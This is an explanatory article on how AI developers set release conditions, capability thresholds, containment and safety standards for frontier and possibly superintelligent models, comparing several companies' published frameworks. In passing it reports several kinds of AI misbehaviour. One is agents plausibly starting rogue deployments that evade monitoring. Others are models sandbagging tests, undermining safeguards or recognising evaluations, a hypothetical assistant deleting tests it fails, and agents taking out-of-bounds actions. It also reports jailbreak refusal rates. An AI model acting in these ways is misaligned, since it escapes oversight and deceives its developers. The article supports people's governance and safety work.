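# Release conditions and containment for superintelligent AI

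## What is being decided when an advanced AI is released

Release conditions are the requirements an AI model has to meet before its developer lets more people use it, or lets them use it more freely. Companies write most of these conditions for themselves, though governments have begun to add their own. A condition may concern the model (it must refuse to help build a weapon), the users (only vetted security firms get access) or the company (it must be able to stop thieves from copying the model). The related practice of containment limits what an AI system can reach or affect, whatever the system is trying to do. Both become harder as systems become more capable, and are hardest for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans across nearly all intellectual work.

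### Superintelligence and the models of 2026

Definitions of superintelligence differ slightly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in 1997 as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", a definition that TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala quote in their Alignment Forum entry on the term. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define it in *Superintelligence Strategy* as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". The Future of Life Institute uses much the same definition in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.

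Nobody has built a system that meets any of these definitions. Frontier models, the most capable models of their time, surpass experts in some fields but fall short of ordinary competence in others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, calls this profile "jagged" because the same system excels on difficult benchmarks but fails at some basic tasks and struggles with unfamiliar interfaces. The report covers evidence up to December 2025, and models have since improved further in their strongest areas. By September 2026, *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026), described models as becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems. OpenAI also wrote in 2026 that AI was speeding up parts of its research but was not yet driving its own improvement without people.

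Pachocki also points out that an AI can become very dangerous by surpassing people at enough things, even if it does not match them at everything. A model that finds flaws in banking software overnight but does many other tasks poorly would be a long way from superintelligence, yet its developer would still have to decide who may use it.

### From training to release

A model starts as a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between them. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network huge amounts of text, images and other data for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. In post-training, the developer refines the model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers, testing it between rounds. The finished weights are a very large set of numbers,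 and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The developer then surrounds the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests.

A company's own staff use a model long before its customers do. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, internally from 24 February 2026. It announced the model six weeks later but gave access only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. At the time, Anthropic had no plan for a general release because it expected broad access to speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers.

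Release is therefore a matter of degree. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual, gated and hosted release among the strategies that developers might match to different levels of risk. Four degrees of exposure cover most cases.

| Degree of exposure | Who can use the model | Who holds the weights | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The company that built it | The developer | Use of the model |
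| Restricted release | Selected outside users as well | The developer | Outside access |
| General release | Any customer | The developer | Outside access |
| Open-weight release | Anyone who downloads it | Anyone who downloads it | Nothing |

Withdrawing access to a model removes only some of the risk. In a footnote to *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, points out that withdrawing a model from customers ends the harm they could do with it, and stopping internal use ends the harm from internal use, but the weights still exist and could be stolen. METR therefore considers training a model much less reversible than serving it. A developer also can't take back what users have already obtained from the model, such as a working cyberattack. Competitors can also train a "student" model on a stronger model's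 answers, a technique called distillation, and so gain some of its abilities without access to its weights.

A developer can release a private model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterward. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), produced by the governance group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. After publication, the developer cannot restrict access, monitor for abuse or roll the model back, and a fix reaches only the users who choose to install it. People with the skill and hardware can retrain the model to remove its refusals, then share the altered copy. Even well-meaning retraining on ordinary data can weaken the refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls managing such misuse a shared international interest,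 because the risks cross borders once the weights are public.

Open models also have benefits. Outside researchers can inspect them, hospitals can run them without sending patient records anywhere, and security teams don't have to depend on a few suppliers. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open models take so much computing power to run and retrain that well-resourced groups account for most of the misuse risk at the frontier. These points don't settle whether a given model should be open. But a mistaken open-weight release is permanent, so there is good reason to want better evidence beforehand than a company would need for a service it can switch off.

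### Risk before release

METR argues that a powerful AI can endanger the public before the company releases it. Thieves may steal the weights, an employee may use the model for an attack, or the model may pursue goals that nobody gave it, possibly during training. This makes AI different from cars, for which crash tests before sale make sense because the danger falls mainly on the buyer.

Models deployed internally also tend to have weaker safeguards than the versions customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can read private code, run programs on company servers and launch training runs. A company tolerates this because it controls the environment, knows its users and gets more work out of the model. But a misbehaving model or a malicious employee could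 do more harm with the same permissions. Delaney and colleagues worry particularly about sabotage of safety research and tampering with the training of the next model, damage that could compound before anyone noticed. Outsiders would also be slow to notice, because internal use produces no customer complaints or press coverage, and regulators depend largely on what the company reports, even where new laws in California, New York and the European Union touch on internal use.

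METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provides the most direct outside evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR examined whether agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected their robustness to increase substantially within months.

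This is less reassuring than the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which held that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently. However, each company in the METR assessment could drop out silently or redact private information, and METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central. These terms make the public account more likely to omit bad news than to exaggerate it.

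### Contained, aligned, misused

Alignment means making a system try to do what its developers and users intend. A system can have alignment without containment, or the reverse, though the two are easy to confuse because both aim to prevent harm. For example, a coding assistant that has learned to delete any test its program fails is misaligned, but it is contained if its developer runs it on a copy of the code, on a computer with no network connection. It still cheats, but the cheating can't affect anything important. An assistant that tries to do what its users want is aligned, but if it has the company's passwords and an open internet connection, it is uncontained and could do serious damage by mistake.

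The disconnected computer in the example is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain a model's actions. Sandboxes are one kind of safeguard, a measure that reduces the harm a model could do. Others include refusals, classifiers (automatic filters that flag dangerous requests or answers), access limits, monitoring and security. AISafety.info's *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) records that OpenAI's safety policy lists value alignment and "architectural containment" as separate safeguards. Separating them is sensible while alignment remains patchy. Pachocki writes that in an incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but still took other actions that were out of bounds.

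An advanced AI can cause harm through misuse, where a person sets out to do damage and the model helps, perhaps by doing exactly what it was told, or through misaligned action, where the model does something harmful that nobody asked for. Refusals, account monitoring and vetted access may stop a criminal customer, but they do little about a misaligned agent working for the company's own engineers.

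The two dangers also require different tests. To judge the danger of misuse, testers need to know what the model can do. To judge the danger of misaligned action, they also need to know what it would do when it does not think it is being tested. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, makes this harder to learn, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common. AISafety.info's comparison of the Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI policies found that all three concentrated on misuse. That focus may become less adequate. Pachocki expects the boundary between misuse and misaligned action to blur, because an agent trained and instructed to do harm is likely to go further than its operator intended.

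### Where release conditions came from

In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* proposed an international authority that could inspect the most capable systems and restrict how widely companies deployed them. No such authority followed. Instead, companies adopted a kind of policy that Anthropic acknowledges was suggested by the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR grew.

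Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published on 19 September 2023, was the first such policy from a major developer. It defined "AI safety levels", loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, with stricter measures for more dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the policy's most notable commitment as the promise to pause scaling models, or delay deploying them, whenever their capabilities outran the required safety procedures. A week after the policy was published, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explained the general idea and warned that voluntary commitments would probably not be enough.

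The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes commitments under which, if a model has capability X, the developer must delay deployment or development until protections Y are in place. X is a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. In the paper's example, X is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such coaching, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect dangerous abilities soon can count on timely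 protections, and those who think such abilities will never arrive can agree without expecting to do much more than some testing.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own. Four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, and eleven describe security for the weights. Fewer make the more demanding commitments, with nine stating conditions for halting a deployment and eight for halting development. The policies also keep changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them since February 2026, so a threshold quoted from an early version may no longer apply.

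### The decisions in order

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* states that no one should deploy superintelligent systems "without being able to robustly align and control ...". Turning this condition into a release decision takes several steps.

A developer must first choose which abilities will trigger special conditions, because testers cannot check for a threshold that nobody has defined. It must then decide how safe a model must be if it crosses one. According to AISafety.info, Google DeepMind's 2025 policy makes deployment depend on a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. People disagree about what is safe enough, including how much residual risk (the risk left after counting the safeguards) anyone should accept. They also disagree about whether a developer may point instead to marginal risk, the risk its model adds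 to what other developers' models already pose.

Containment has to be ready before the tests, because training and testing mean running a model whose abilities nobody yet knows. It is an open question whether any containment would hold a system more capable than its makers. Testers then try to establish whether the model has crossed a threshold, and the company decides whether to release it, to whom first, and what would justify widening or restricting access. Competitors may be pressing ahead at the same time, and governments and independent evaluators may or may not have the power to stop a release.

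## Choosing the capabilities that trigger conditions

A developer that promises extra care with dangerous models has to decide beforehand which capabilities it counts as dangerous. If it defines them loosely, it can argue later, when it has a finished product to release, that the model doesn't quite meet the definition.

### What makes a good threshold

Developers set a threshold by working backward from a harm. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets the threshold at the minimum abilities it would need to do so.

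Someone who wanted to start an epidemic with a biological weapon would need a pathogen, the laboratory skill to grow it and some way to spread it, and most people lack the skill. A model that could coach a novice through the laboratory work would remove that barrier. A biology exam score is easy to measure but would make a poor threshold, because a model might pass the exam and still be unable to coach a novice.

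Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks an ability most closely only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to test for the abilities involved. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It must be "net new", meaning that the same attacker could not have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, the damage must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

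Because a capability must be testable to make the main list, one that nobody knows how to measure can be left off, however dangerous it might be. OpenAI puts such capabilities into "Research Categories", which it studies without setting High or Critical levels for them.

Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI measures a model's help to a weapon-maker against the tools of 2021, and Google measures it against a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These baselines stay fixed as the technology improves. If companies instead compared each model with last year's models, every release might add only a little, and the industry could reach a very dangerous ability without any model crossing a threshold.

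A threshold must also trip early enough for the developer to prepare. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main ones to catch a model that might cross a main threshold before the next full assessment. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that the tests in one domain were not designed to establish that buffer. The company dropped the number in October 2024 because the science of testing could not support confident predictions about how large a buffer to require.

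Capability thresholds that give earlier warning tend to be harder to measure. OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement, for example, can be met by either a superhuman research agent, which OpenAI calls the "leading indicator", or several months of greatly accelerated progress, which it calls the "lagging indicator". The lagging indicator is probably easier to verify, but it is met only after the acceleration has lasted for months.

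### The main definitions compared

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all base their policies on capability thresholds, but only OpenAI and Google grade them. OpenAI's High level covers abilities that significantly increase existing risks, and requires safeguards before deployment. Its Critical level covers abilities that create a new kind of threat, and requires safeguards during development too. Google has Critical Capability Levels for severe harm and, since April 2026, lower Tracked Capability Levels for significant but not severe harm. Anthropic has four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons.

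| Domain | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | *Non-novel weapons:* significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and deploy, potentially catastrophic weapons. *Novel weapons:* can substitute for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need | *High:* gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. *Critical:* enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a threat without human intervention | *Tracked:* helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks causing significant harm. *Critical:* helps them enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
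| Cyber | No threshold | *High:* removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. *Critical:* develops working exploits for unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | *Critical:* helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
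| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation | *High:* equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineering assistant, compared with 2024. *Critical:* a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generational improvement in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months | *Critical (acceleration):* use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. *Critical (automation):* can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at roughly comparable cost |
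| Misalignment | People rely heavily on the system, and it has enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that sabotage leading to a later global catastrophe is plausible | No High or Critical level; several related Research Categories | *Tracked:* has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control |
| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold in this framework | *Critical (exploratory):* can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes contexts, adding expected harm at severe scale |

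All of these definitions may change. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December. OpenAI is rewriting its framework because models are approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August. OpenAI was still applying the cyber definition from version 2 that month.

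The companies agree most closely on biology, where each has a threshold for helping people without much expertise or money. Anthropic defines its terms in the most detail. Its definition of novel weapons, which it revised in May 2026, covers weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The scarce experts it refers to are world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds of them, and the team replacing them might have millions of dollars and include recent PhDs from top programs.

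Google's wording leaves much more to the company's judgment. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the same test results show that a model adds "expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold is clearer because it describes actions a tester could observe, although "many" and "hardened" still need interpretation.

Misalignment doesn't fit neatly into a capability threshold, because the danger depends partly on what the model is used for. Anthropic labels the relevant column "Capability or usage threshold". A model could therefore cross the threshold without any change to its weights, if the company let it review its successor's training code.

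### Gaps between the policies

The most surprising gap in the table is Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold. In April 2026 the company limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability, so it can hold a model back without a written threshold. But a customer or regulator reading the policy beforehand could not have predicted what level of hacking ability would lead the company to do so.

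OpenAI handles misalignment indirectly. Its Research Categories include acting for long periods without direction, underperforming on purpose in tests, undermining safeguards, and surviving and replicating without help. The first three can affect what OpenAI requires of a model, mostly once the model reaches a High or Critical level in another domain. For example, a model with High cyber ability needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. A model that reached only the High level for self-improvement would need security controls but not those safeguards. It seems to need them more than the cyber model does, since a model doing much of a company's research has many opportunities for sabotage.

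OpenAI also lists nuclear and radiological weapons as a Research Category, whereas Google includes them in the same domain as biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons.

OpenAI's first framework had a threshold for persuasion, with the Critical level set at content persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief that runs against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in 2025, saying that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm. The commentator thezvi rejected this argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, writing that persuasion may call for a response from society, but that this does not excuse OpenAI from responding as well.

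Google kept a manipulation threshold but labels it exploratory. It also notes that this harm would develop more slowly than other kinds and that society could defend itself, which may be why manipulation does not easily meet OpenAI's requirement of immediate or irreparable damage. The companies now differ less, because OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to meet Californian and European legal requirements, and it covers both harmful manipulation and loss of control.

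Four other large developers published policies in 2025 that divide up the risks in their own ways, though later revisions may have changed the details:

- Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* tracks weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy, and rates a model's risk in each from low to critical. Autonomy includes the ability to do AI research.
- Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta rates a model high-risk if it would significantly help someone toward a catastrophic outcome, and critical if it would uniquely enable one. The framework has no threshold for automated research.
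- Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* has thresholds for weapons proliferation, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. The last applies to AI that could replace human researchers and develop frontier models on its own.
- xAI's *Risk Management Framework* relies on test scores. A model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as those about biological weapons, and lie in fewer than half the cases on an honesty benchmark.

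xAI's limits have the advantage of being exact. But they measure how a model behaves with its safeguards on, so a model could become far more capable without crossing either line.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Automated AI research has the most elaborate definitions, and Anthropic's is the most elaborate. In principle, its threshold covers AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in any field where fast progress might threaten international security. Anthropic mentions energy, robotics and weapons, but for now it evaluates only AI research, which it finds easier to assess. A model or a trend can meet the threshold in either of two ways.

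The first requires that Anthropic's models be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five.

The second is acceleration. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without a significant contribution from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that the automation of research, rather than more staff or chips, explains a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

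"Double" is easy to misread because AI progress multiplies. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold gain in effective compute:

3 × 3 = 9

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years into one. The second year multiplies the result of the first, so the gain is 81-fold rather than 18-fold:

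9 × 9 = 81

On the same figures, if computing power still only triples, algorithmic efficiency must supply the remaining factor of 27. Researchers would have to fit three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) into one.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a similar figure, about 2.5 to 3 times the normal pace, and then estimates how much faster researchers must work to reach it. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and experimental computing matter equally, and computing stays on its usual path, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times as much labor. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the requirement at four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the estimate to about ten times, though Cotra stresses that the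 true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

With Anthropic's figures and Cotra's simple model, doubling researchers' output would make algorithms improve only about 1.4 times as fast as usual. Effective compute would grow about 14-fold in a year, compared with the normal 9-fold and the 81-fold that Anthropic's threshold requires. Overall progress would be only about a fifth faster. A company can therefore report that AI has made its engineers twice as productive and still be far from the threshold.

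OpenAI's lagging indicator is much harder to meet. An improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3 would have to take about four weeks, five times as fast as in 2024, and that pace would have to last several months. Google requires progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gives no number. If AI tripled a laboratory's pace of progress, the laboratory could meet Anthropic's test and probably Google's, but not OpenAI's lagging indicator.

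### Why the definition keeps changing

Anthropic's 2023 policy focused on whether a model could copy itself and survive independently, and had no threshold for AI research. In October 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for stronger safeguards. It turned that threshold into a checkpoint for further testing and added a threshold for AI research.

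In March 2025 Anthropic split the new threshold into one level for automating entry-level research and another for dramatic acceleration. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it liked.

Version 3.0 followed two weeks later and referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers could not tell whether the company meant twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of its researchers, which are very different. In April the company settled on progress in capabilities.

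Another problem had emerged by July. New ideas could become so scarce that progress would slow sharply without AI, and AI's help could exactly make up for the loss. AI would then be doing much of the work, but the overall pace would look normal. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might continue rather than accelerate. It conceded that the threshold, which is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, "has proven difficult to operationalize".

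Part of the difficulty is inherent, because Anthropic wants to detect a feedback loop in which AI improves AI but cannot observe one directly. It can roughly measure the overall pace of progress, but that pace has many causes. AI's own contribution is more relevant, but estimating it means guessing how the research would have gone without AI.

A less charitable reading is also possible, because both clarifications in 2026 chose the interpretation that was harder to meet, and the company made them while its models were approaching the threshold. The company also says on its policy page that the April revision did not significantly affect the substance of the policy, although the policy's changelog mentions "some substantive changes" to this definition.

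*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic declared even the stricter threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the words "observe or expect" allow the company to act on a forecast. But a threshold that depends on a whole company's rate of progress is little help in deciding whether to release a particular model.

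### From safety levels to arguments

Anthropic has also changed what its thresholds trigger. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the AI Safety Levels in the original policy were the protections required at each level of capability. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could deploy or store a model that had passed a threshold only after implementing the next set of safeguards, ASL-3, and checking that the model did not need stronger ones.

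Anthropic gradually moved away from this scheme. In 2024 it stopped applying the levels to models and used them only to label sets of safeguards. In 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below, reasoning that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in fixed groups. A model might be close to a threshold in biology but far from one in research.

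Version 3.0 then dropped predefined levels for future models. Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" as a name for its existing protections, but it now considers a fixed list of future controls "overly rigid". For each threshold, Version 3.0 describes what a developer should be able to argue. For non-novel weapons, for example, a developer should make a strong argument that using the model or stealing its weights will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

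This makes sense as engineering, because a list written in 2023 could easily have required a filter that later became obsolete or missed a better one. But checking whether a company has installed a listed control is much easier than judging whether its argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges this problem, noting that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

### No threshold for superintelligence

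None of these policies names superintelligence as a threshold. OpenAI comes closest with its "superhuman research-scientist agent", which would surpass people at one kind of work. Google mentions "potentially superhuman AI systems" only when explaining why a model that could automate its research teams would need exceptional security.

Automated AI research is the nearest substitute. It makes sense to use it because an AI that can do the work of a top AI laboratory might help build systems that surpass people at everything else. Google expects that unrestricted access to such a model, with enough computing power, could quickly lead to abilities far beyond its other thresholds. Cotra argues that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

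The automated-research threshold is still an imperfect substitute. Thousands of agents could dramatically speed up research by writing code and running experiments, yet remain poor at diplomacy or military strategy. Companies would then cross the threshold well before superintelligence, which is useful in a warning. The greater weakness is that these policies set no higher threshold, although the risks could grow enormously between automated research and AI that outperforms people at nearly everything.

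A planned Anthropic policy may fill part of this gap. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is preparing a policy on how fast AI should be developed, to accompany its safeguards for individual models.

### For and against fixed thresholds

The best reason to fix thresholds in advance is that companies judge more honestly before they have a product to sell. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, met its definition of Critical cyber capability, which it had published more than a year earlier. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI might have done the same without a framework, but with the definition already public, it would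 have been harder to treat the results as routine.

Fixed thresholds also help people outside the company prepare for an ability before it arrives, compare developers, and notice when a definition changes.

The main argument against setting capability thresholds years ahead is that nobody knows enough to write good ones. Anthropic has since judged its early threshold for self-copying too low. It also had to choose tests before seeing the models, and later warned that predefined tests can miss new risks or trigger too soon.

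A sharp threshold can also suggest more precision than the evidence allows. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, when the threshold was 2. No plausible measure of AI progress is accurate enough to make that difference meaningful. Crossing a threshold also doesn't necessarily mean that disaster is close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

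Some critics doubt that the thresholds bind anyone. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, praises the framework's clearer structure but objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how much assurance OpenAI needs, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, acknowledges that the company could always revise its policy, though many people had seen it as a way of binding itself.

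These objections apply more to fixed tests and fixed lists of controls than to fixed thresholds. A company can commit to a threshold defined by a particular harm, a route to it and a baseline for comparison, then improve its tests as it learns. A measurement of 1.97 would then be a reason to start preparing rather than wait for 2. Revisions deserve more suspicion when a model is already near a threshold. Anthropic publishes its changes and needs its board's approval to make them, but the board only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the company's oversight body. If the trust had to consent to any change that made a threshold harder to reach, the company could still make honest corrections, but it would be harder to change a threshold for convenience.

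## Deciding how much safety to require

Once a model has crossed a threshold, its developer has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Safeguards don't work every time, so a company that insisted on zero risk could never release such a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each written a standard for what is safe enough, but none of these standards is numerical.

### The standards in force

| Company | What it requires | Who decides | What it leaves to judgment |
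|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | How unlikely severe harm must be |
| Anthropic | A published judgment on whether the benefits justify the risks, with a "strong argument" for safety as the goal for the whole industry | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy | What makes an argument strong, and how to weigh benefits against risks |
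| Google | Residual risk at an "acceptable level", supported by a safety case if the model has reached a Critical Capability Level | An internal governance body | What level is acceptable |

OpenAI first lists the plausible ways a planned release could lead to severe harm. For each one, it chooses safeguards, a way to measure them, and a score they have to reach. Staff gather the results in a Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the residual risk and any weaknesses in the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend the release, ask for more testing, or reject the safeguards and suggest alternatives.

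Individual safeguards therefore have targets, but the overall risk does not. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers smaller disasters (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident), also sets no target for overall risk, requiring only that residual risk stay within "acceptable levels". However, it usefully requires OpenAI to write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would invalidate that justification.

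The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that "sufficiently minimize" would suit any level of danger equally well. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the framework, OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. The framework gives examples of safeguards and ways to test them, though OpenAI warns against treating these as a checklist. Like Anthropic, OpenAI leaves the means open, but a goal needs some measure of success, which "sufficiently" does not provide.

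OpenAI first applied the standard to a model at its Critical level in September 2026. The framework listed no safeguards for that level and required the company to halt development until it had specified some. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) set out the requirements that its Astra model's safeguards had to meet before release, and concluded that they met them. Part of the evidence came from tests using jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model past its restrictions. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

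About 1 request in 12 still got past Astra's refusals. OpenAI also has filters and account monitoring, so the overall risk depends on how often they fail to catch the requests that get past the refusals. The announcement didn't give that rate. Outsiders could see that the model had improved a great deal, but they couldn't check whether it had improved enough.

Anthropic recommends a "strong argument" standard, which sounds more demanding, for the whole industry but doesn't promise to follow it alone. It expects to meet the recommendation for non-novel weapons and misaligned models but doesn't guarantee that it will. For novel weapons, it recommends that developers make jailbreaks and theft difficult even for well-funded, well-staffed attackers, but it promises only that its own protections will be at least as strong as its existing ones and cover more uses.

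Anthropic commits to explaining its decisions. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the risk left after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model seems to add little to the risk from other developers' models.

Weighing benefits makes sense in principle, because withholding a model also does harm, such as leaving in place software flaws that defenders would have found with it. Medicines regulators make similar trade-offs, but they don't sell the medicine, and most of the risk falls on patients who have agreed to take it. Anthropic's executives have to weigh benefits that go partly to their own company against risks to people who have no say. To address this, the company shows the full report to at least 200 employees, the board and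 the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This makes a bad argument harder to hide, though in most cases the two executives can still go ahead if others disagree.

Google has the firmest procedure. A model that reaches a Critical Capability Level for misuse can't go to outside customers until a governance body has reviewed its safety case and found the remaining risk acceptable. For automated research, the rule also covers high-risk internal uses, such as building Google's own security infrastructure. The reviewers may consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what other public models can already do.

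Google is also the most open about how imprecise the final judgment is. It says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and it wants proportionate safeguards, "balancing safety with innovation". Google might therefore accept more risk where safeguards would be expensive, but it does not say how much more.

### What a safety case adds

A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that people can check. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that could coach a novice in making a biological weapon. Its main claim might be that the release won't significantly raise the chance of an attack. It might support this by arguing that novices can't get past the filters with any realistic effort, that monitoring would catch the few who did before they learned enough, and that thieves couldn't steal the weights. Each of these claims needs its own evidence,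 such as the results of paying experts to attack the filters. If someone later finds a reliable jailbreak, the developer knows that the claim about the filters has failed and can check whether monitoring is good enough without them.

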